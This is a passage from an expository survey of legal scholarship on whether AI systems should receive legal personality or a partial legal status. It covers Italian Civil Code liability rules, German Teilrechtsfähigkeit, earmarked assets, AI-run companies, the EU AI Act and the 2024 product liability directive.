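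Bertolini and Episcopo distinguish ontological reasons for granting a status, which concern what the entity is, from functional reasons, which concern what the status would achieve. They find no ontological reason to grant one to AI. The systems they describe can choose how to carry out a task, but humans set the goal, and the systems have no moral awareness. Their unpredictability does not require the law to treat them as responsible either. An employee is far more autonomous than a machine, yet the law can make the employer pay for harm the employee causes.

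They also write that an agent can bind a principal without having legal capacity, as long as the principal has it. This would explain how Morotti's robot could make contracts, but it would remove the need to call the robot a subject. This argument also goes further than article 1389 of the Civil Code, which assumes that the representative is already a subject.

Functional reasons may still justify a legal status for a specific class of applications. Bertolini and Episcopo give the example of software agents on capital markets. Registration could show which tasks an agent may perform and whom it represents. The status could also simplify legal relations or separate assets.

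Bertolini and Episcopo are less convinced that legal personality helps with liability. In the purchasing example, the agent's €20,000 comes from the firm, so making the agent a debtor does not add a new source of money. If the agent earned fees, the money would come from its customers. Insurance, a simple cap on damages or a compensation fund might serve the same purpose. They therefore want these tools compared for each type of application, and criticise the European Parliament for ruling out legal personality for all AI systems in October 2020.

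They insist that such a status would imply no moral standing. Rights to protect a robot's own interests might follow if the law recognised the robot because of its nature, but not if the law did so to separate some assets. D'Urso similarly regards AI's inability to feel as the main obstacle to recognising it because of its nature, but considers an electronic personality possible, and perhaps desirable, for limited legal purposes that ultimately serve human beings.

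### Partial legal capacity in German law

German law has a comparable concept, Teilrechtsfähigkeit (partial legal capacity), which allows an entity to hold rights and duties only under specific rules. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Mocanu, 2022) examines a proposal to give AI systems this status as far as their role as "sophisticated servants" requires. Jurists defined the concept in the 1930s, and the Nazi regime's lawyers used it to disenfranchise Jews in practice. Courts continued to use it in judgments on the unborn and on the preliminary company (Vorgesellschaft), which its founders have set up but not yet registered.

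Mocanu describes the unborn child and the company awaiting registration as entities "in the making". Both normally go on to acquire a settled legal status, the child at birth and the company on registration. They are the strongest case for treating subjectivity as transitional, but this reasoning does not extend to AI, because an AI purchasing agent has no settled later status to acquire. Mocanu's other German examples, the civil-law company and the homeowners' association, are closer to AI because they can keep a limited capacity permanently, much as Bianca thought the Italian condominium does.

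The main attraction of partial capacity is that it starts with very little and requires a reason for each addition, whereas full personality starts with a broad set of rights and requires reasons for removing any of them. A legislator could let an AI system make purchases without explaining why the system has no constitutional rights or rights as a worker. Falzea's objection to partial subjects would remain, since someone would still have to decide which of the other rules apply.

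The limits depend on a clear statement of the system's function. Mocanu notes that companies' statutes are often too vague to restrain their activities, and suggests registers that list the functions of AI systems and the capacities the systems need. Mocanu also thinks partial capacity makes sense only if legal personhood can consist of different combinations of rights and duties. The legal theorist Visa Kurki describes legal personhood as a bundle, but Mocanu prefers to describe it as a gradient, because the kinds of rights and duties matter as well as their number.

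Mocanu's later paper, *Degrees of AI Personhood*, makes the proposal more concrete, according to *Legal personhood for models Novelli et al and Mocanu*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. Sufficiently capable systems would have a limited capacity to act over assets assigned to them, and would use those assets to meet civil liability. Morotti's robot has a capacity to act but lacks this duty. Mocanu's system would have both, so it would be a subject even on the stricter definition. Mocanu also suggests that compulsory insurance may be necessary. In the purchasing example, a policy covering contractual debts could pay the supplier the missing €30,000. The commentary objects that neither assets nor insurance would stop a dangerous system from causing further harm, and that the proposal does not deal with criminal enforcement.

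## Objections, alternatives and current law, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 onwards, several Italian writers doubted that AI needs a legal status. Tassone (2023), in *Riflessioni su intelligenza artificiale e soggettività giuridica*, collected arguments on both sides from copyright, where a legal subject owns works, company law, where it takes decisions, and tort law, where it pays for harm. He thought scholars had paid little attention to the possible models for regulating AI's subjectivity, and he outlined his own set of rules.

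### Who owns and who pays

Copyright law can deal with machine-generated works without creating a new legal subject. Jacinto (2025), in *Studi sulle ‘soggettività problematiche’*, discusses works that a machine generates with only secondary human input. Protecting them might encourage the market, but no human being seems to deserve the right, and the machine was never free to decide whether to create anything. According to the common view, any material human contribution, however small, is enough for copyright, and a work without one belongs to the public domain. Photographs once raised a similar problem in France. Some lawyers denied them any protection, arguing that the camera merely copied nature, others gave the right to the camera's manufacturer, and only a few judges favoured the photographer.

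A picture can do without an owner, but an injured person needs someone to sue. Jacinto finds that Italian writers have tried almost every liability rule available. Many would use product liability, which makes the manufacturer pay. Others turn to the Civil Code:

| Rule | AI resembles | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2050 | A dangerous activity | Whoever carries it on, unless they took all suitable precautions |
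| Article 2051 | A thing in someone's custody | The custodian, unless a chance event caused the harm |
| Article 2052 | An animal | The owner or user, with the same defence |
| Article 2047 | A person unable to understand or will | The supervisor, unless they could not have prevented the act |
| Article 2049 | An employee | The employer |

The civil lawyer Claudio Scognamiglio objects to the last two rules because they presuppose a human wrongdoer. Yet under all five, a human being or an organisation pays, and Jacinto concludes that the real issue is who should bear the cost of the damage. As an exception, Article 2047 lets the judge order the person who caused the harm to pay a fair indemnity if the victim gets nothing from the supervisor. An AI system could pay this indemnity only if it had money of its own.

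### More delegation, more liability

Morotti saw the fact that some systems act beyond their users' control as a reason to recognise them. Bellizzi di San Lorenzo (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact in *“Intelligenza artificiale” tra oggettività e soggettività giuridica*, arguing that the more a machine can replace human judgement, the more firmly the law should treat it as an instrument and hold the person who relied on it liable.

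Bellizzi di San Lorenzo argues that every automated process goes back to a human decision, even if sensors trigger the individual steps. The mathematics of a deep neural network may be open to inspection, but nobody can explain in ordinary language why a given input led to a given output. Users may be unable to foresee what such a system will decide, but they can foresee that nobody will be able to reconstruct the decision afterwards. Relying on the system anyway is therefore a dangerous activity under article 2050, and the danger grows with the degree of automation and the stakes. He also thinks "delegation" is the wrong word, because a delegation transfers powers to someone and here there is nobody to receive them. The user therefore remains fully liable.

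Liability then depends on who could intervene. If an automated car fails to recognise a pedestrian, the operator who did not intervene in time is liable. A doctor is liable for a machine-assisted diagnosis because they make the final check. Operators with little room to intervene are less at fault, unless they chose to use the system. If the machine leaves no room for human action, whoever decided its scope of action is liable, and only force majeure or a chance event excuses them.

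This is a good answer to the argument from unpredictability. The victim of a delivery robot can claim the full €50,000 from the firm that chose to use it, however much money is in the robot's account. It is a less complete case against any legal status. Bellizzi di San Lorenzo accepts that legislators may create subjects other than human beings, provided they respect the constitutional value of the person, and Morotti's attenuated subjectivity would leave the user's liability unchanged. Bellizzi di San Lorenzo's argument also concerns harm, so it is little help when a hotel's program offers a €900 room for €9 and a judge has to decide whose mistake counts.

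Writers who agree that AI is not a legal subject still disagree about the standard of liability. Article 2050 excuses defendants who took all suitable precautions, so it is more lenient than the strict liability Bellizzi di San Lorenzo describes. In *La regolazione giuridica dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2024), Bocchini also denies that AI systems are new subjects under existing law, but argues that European rules support a standard of presumed fault.

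### Things, rivers and officeholders

Some legal systems now recognise animals or rivers as persons. Sabatino (2024), in *Sistemi di intelligenza artificiale e soggettività giuridica di entità non umane*, asks whether this trend could extend to an electronic person, and concludes that AI belongs in the legal category of things. She relies in particular on article 2 of the Constitution, which protects the human person, and on article 9. Since a 2022 reform, article 9 has also protected the environment, biodiversity and ecosystems, and it leaves the protection of animals to legislation. Sabatino wants the discussion to focus on the interests of human beings, nature and animals.

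Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, points out that the reform did not turn animals into legal subjects. The state must protect them, but they hold no rights. Anyone who argues for AI subjectivity by analogy with animals therefore relies on a status that Italian law has not granted even to beings that can suffer. The comparison does not rule out giving AI a legal status for practical purposes, since companies have one and cannot suffer either.

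Jacinto's account of New Zealand's Whanganui river gives a stronger reason for doubt. The statute creates a board, a fund and an office of two people, one chosen by the Māori community and one by the government. Jacinto wonders whether the legal person is the river or this set of bodies, which looks much like a foundation for protecting it. He allows that the bodies may differ from an ordinary foundation because they act for the river's own biological interests, which can conflict with human ones.

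Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a 2026 paper (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*) that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. Her examples include the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), the company, the Hindu idol, the waqf (an Islamic endowment) and the river. She says AI agents reverse this arrangement because they act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in charge.

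Albania's AI minister, Diella, is a weak counterexample because, according to Pizzetti, Prime Minister Edi Rama keeps full political and legal responsibility for it. The system began as a chatbot on the government's services portal and became minister of state for AI in 2025.

The Italian unrecognised association closely follows Rajagopalan's pattern, since its president represents it in court and the people who act for it are liable for its debts. A legislator who gave a program the same status would have to appoint someone to these roles.

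Rajagopalan tests five bases of liability: agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability. All of them fail when nobody can identify either the developer or the deployer of an agent. Making the agent a legal person would let the claimant name it as defendant, but it would have no representative or assets, and the claimant would have no way to stop it. She prefers a system modelled on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It would include registration, identification, verification, proof of financial backing, records of the agent's full lifecycle and a power to suspend the agent.

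People who release an agent anonymously are unlikely to register it, so registration would probably work only if banks, hosting companies and marketplaces refused unregistered agents.

### Separate funds without a new subject

Morotti worried that a robot's fund would be an estate without an owner. Lawyers have long faced the same problem with an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted (eredità giacente). Justinian's law gave such an inheritance a kind of legal personality, while Savigny objected that it had no will. Rudolf von Jhering, another nineteenth-century jurist, held that no right can exist without a holder, but that assets can stay bound to other people's claims while temporarily ownerless. His theory explains a gap between two owners, but it hardly explains a robot's fund, which would never have an owner.

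Modern Italian law often separates assets from the rest of their owner's property without creating a new legal subject. The Court of Cassation treats a trust as a fund tied to a purpose, not as a legal subject, although trusts are among the taxpayers for corporate income tax. In 2021 the Court explained that separate assets are a sufficient basis for tax status, regardless of subjectivity under private law. In 2024 it added that entries in public registers must name the trustee, because the trust itself is not a legal subject.

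Jacinto concludes that people can usually reach the same goal either by creating a legal subject or by setting assets apart. In discussing the rights of nature, he asks what advantage new subjects would bring, and the question is just as relevant to AI.

Articles 2447-bis and following of the Civil Code provide the most developed example. A joint-stock company may dedicate up to 10% of its net assets to specific businesses. The resolution must describe the business, list the assets and include a plan showing that they are adequate. The company enters the resolution in the business register, and existing creditors have 60 days to oppose it. After that, the company's general creditors cannot seize the dedicated assets, and the contractual creditors of that business can normally claim only against those assets.

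Suppose a joint-stock company with net assets of €1 million sets aside €20,000 to back a purchasing agent. The company can pay all its debts, and only one of the two claims below arises.

| Arrangement | Supplier owed €50,000 collects | Injured person owed €50,000 collects | Can the company's bank seize the €20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary account for the agent | €50,000 | €50,000 | Yes |
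| Earmarked assets | €20,000 | €50,000 | No |
| A subsidiary that owns the €20,000 and runs the agent | €20,000 | €20,000, unless the parent is also at fault | No |

Earmarking gives the company most of what supporters of a digital peculium want. It also protects the supplier from the company's other creditors, which a simple cap on liability does not do, and it leaves accident victims with their full claim. However, every contract must mention the earmarking. If the agent omits this from an order, the company owes the other €30,000 as well, though it is easy to program the agent to include it. A more serious limit is that the articles apply only to joint-stock companies, so a family or a small partnership with a purchasing agent cannot use them.

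### Companies that act through AI

Almost anyone can form a company and let an AI make its decisions, a route Sartor suggested in 2002. Jacinto reports that company boards increasingly include bodies made up entirely of AI, mainly for speculative investment.

Shawn Bayern has proposed using the limited liability company to give AI itself legal personality. Jacinto records two objections from Thomas Riehm, a German opponent of electronic personality. The first is that nobody could tell whether the legal subject was one machine or the whole system. The second is that machines would lack the instinct for economic survival that market participants normally have, so markets could collapse. Jacinto's own concern is that the company would shield the makers and owners of the AI from the people it harms. This could evade article 2740, which makes debtors answer for their debts with everything they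 own, except where the law allows a limit.

The risk of evasion is real, but it does not depend on AI. An S.r.l. can start with €1 of capital whether a person or a program runs it. The objection is therefore a better argument for requiring minimum funds and insurance for risky activities than for banning companies that use AI.

Limited liability still does not settle how a program's decision becomes the company's contract. Bocchini looks for an answer in the rules on company representation and apparent authority. He also draws on *actio libera in causa*, the doctrine that people are responsible for what they do while incapacitated if they caused the incapacity. The comparison fits a user who deliberately gives up control, much as in Bellizzi di San Lorenzo's argument.

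Sartor's idea of treating the program as a representative has met more resistance. Article 1389 requires a representative to be able to understand and will the contract. Jacinto suggests that a machine could meet this requirement by following criteria its user set in advance, but he notes that most writers reject the whole idea of a machine as a representative. He also points to a harder case, where the contract is completely at odds with the user's goal and it is doubtful whether the user's general intention still covers it.

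### Pizzetti's legal agentivity

Pizzetti, who teaches at the University of Milan, does not think legislators need to give AI a status now. If they ever do, he suggests a new category between things and legal subjects, called "legal agentivity". It would cover advanced systems that learn and make decisions with some autonomy, which could have limited rights and responsibilities but never dignity.

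In this scheme, human beings are persons from birth, and organisations are persons in a different sense. Legal subjectivity belongs to human life before birth and, in some respects, to the body after death. Because Pizzetti connects subjectivity with human dignity, he thinks extending even a weak form of it to machines would blur a basic distinction. He also wants to leave room for strict special rules for dangerous machines, which would be harder to defend if judges had to weigh the dignity of machines against that of human beings.

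Pizzetti's use of the word "subject" differs from its use in Italian private law. Italian courts treat unrecognised associations as subjects because they have an organisation, assets and a purpose, none of which involves dignity. Pizzetti's scheme has no obvious place for these associations or for partnerships. The unborn child is also an uncertain basis for the scheme, because the Court of Cassation has changed its position.

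Pizzetti distinguishes agentivity, his proposed status to which rights and duties can attach, from Pagallo's peculium, which limits what someone owes. But under the definition that Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor use, an entity with even one right or duty is a subject. In private law, then, agentivity may differ from limited subjectivity only in name. The name could still matter in constitutional law if avoiding the word "subject" made judges less likely to infer that an AI system has dignity.

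However, it would not solve the problem of funding. Pizzetti himself asks who would supply the resources for a robot with full personality to meet its obligations. The same question would arise for a robot with agentivity as soon as it owed anything.

Moro (2026), in *Persona elettronica. Una finzione giuridica per l'intelligenza artificiale*, describes the electronic person of the 2017 resolution as a legal fiction. He criticises the tendency to humanise machines because they imitate human behaviour, and stresses how difficult it is to compare AI with human consciousness. He then asks whether, and how far, advanced systems might still qualify as electronic persons. A legal fiction does not require the machine to resemble a human being, which makes the question easier in one way. But legislators would still need a purpose for the status, and owners can already limit their risk through companies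 and earmarked assets.

### Courts, statutes and product liability

In a 2024 chapter, Novelli, Luciano Floridi, Gunther Teubner and colleagues consider what would have to happen before courts could recognise AI as a person without legislation. AI systems would first have to establish legitimacy in practice, through sustained participation in "socio-digital institutions". The chapter's writers distinguish AI systems that participate merely as instruments from those whose participation goes beyond this. They also give weight to the prevailing theory of personhood and to the state of technology, since people who are optimistic about technology tend to favour broader entitlements for AI than sceptics do.

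The history of unrecognised associations suggests that participation might not be enough for a court to recognise legal subjectivity. When the Court of Cassation treated these associations as subjects in 1976, parties and unions had been using the form for decades, but the judges could also rely on articles 36 to 38 of the Civil Code. Pizzetti finds that neither Italian nor EU law recognises any legal subjectivity for AI systems, so a court would have no similar rules to build on.

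The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, includes autonomy in its definition of AI but attaches no legal status to it. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act bans some practices and places duties on those who supply or use AI, according to the level of risk. In October 2020 the European Parliament wanted new AI rules to begin by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality. Pizzetti reads both the Act and Italy's AI statute, Law 132 of 2025, as treating AI systems as products and leaving their subjectivity unaddressed.

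Neither text specifies who is liable when AI causes harm. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in February 2025. Directive 2024/2853 on defective products counts software as a product, so people whom a defective AI system injures can claim against the manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose it, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. They cover injury to people and certain damage to their property and data, but not unpaid bills. A supplier owed €50,000 for goods that an AI agent ordered must still rely on contract law and on the assets of whoever the contract binds.
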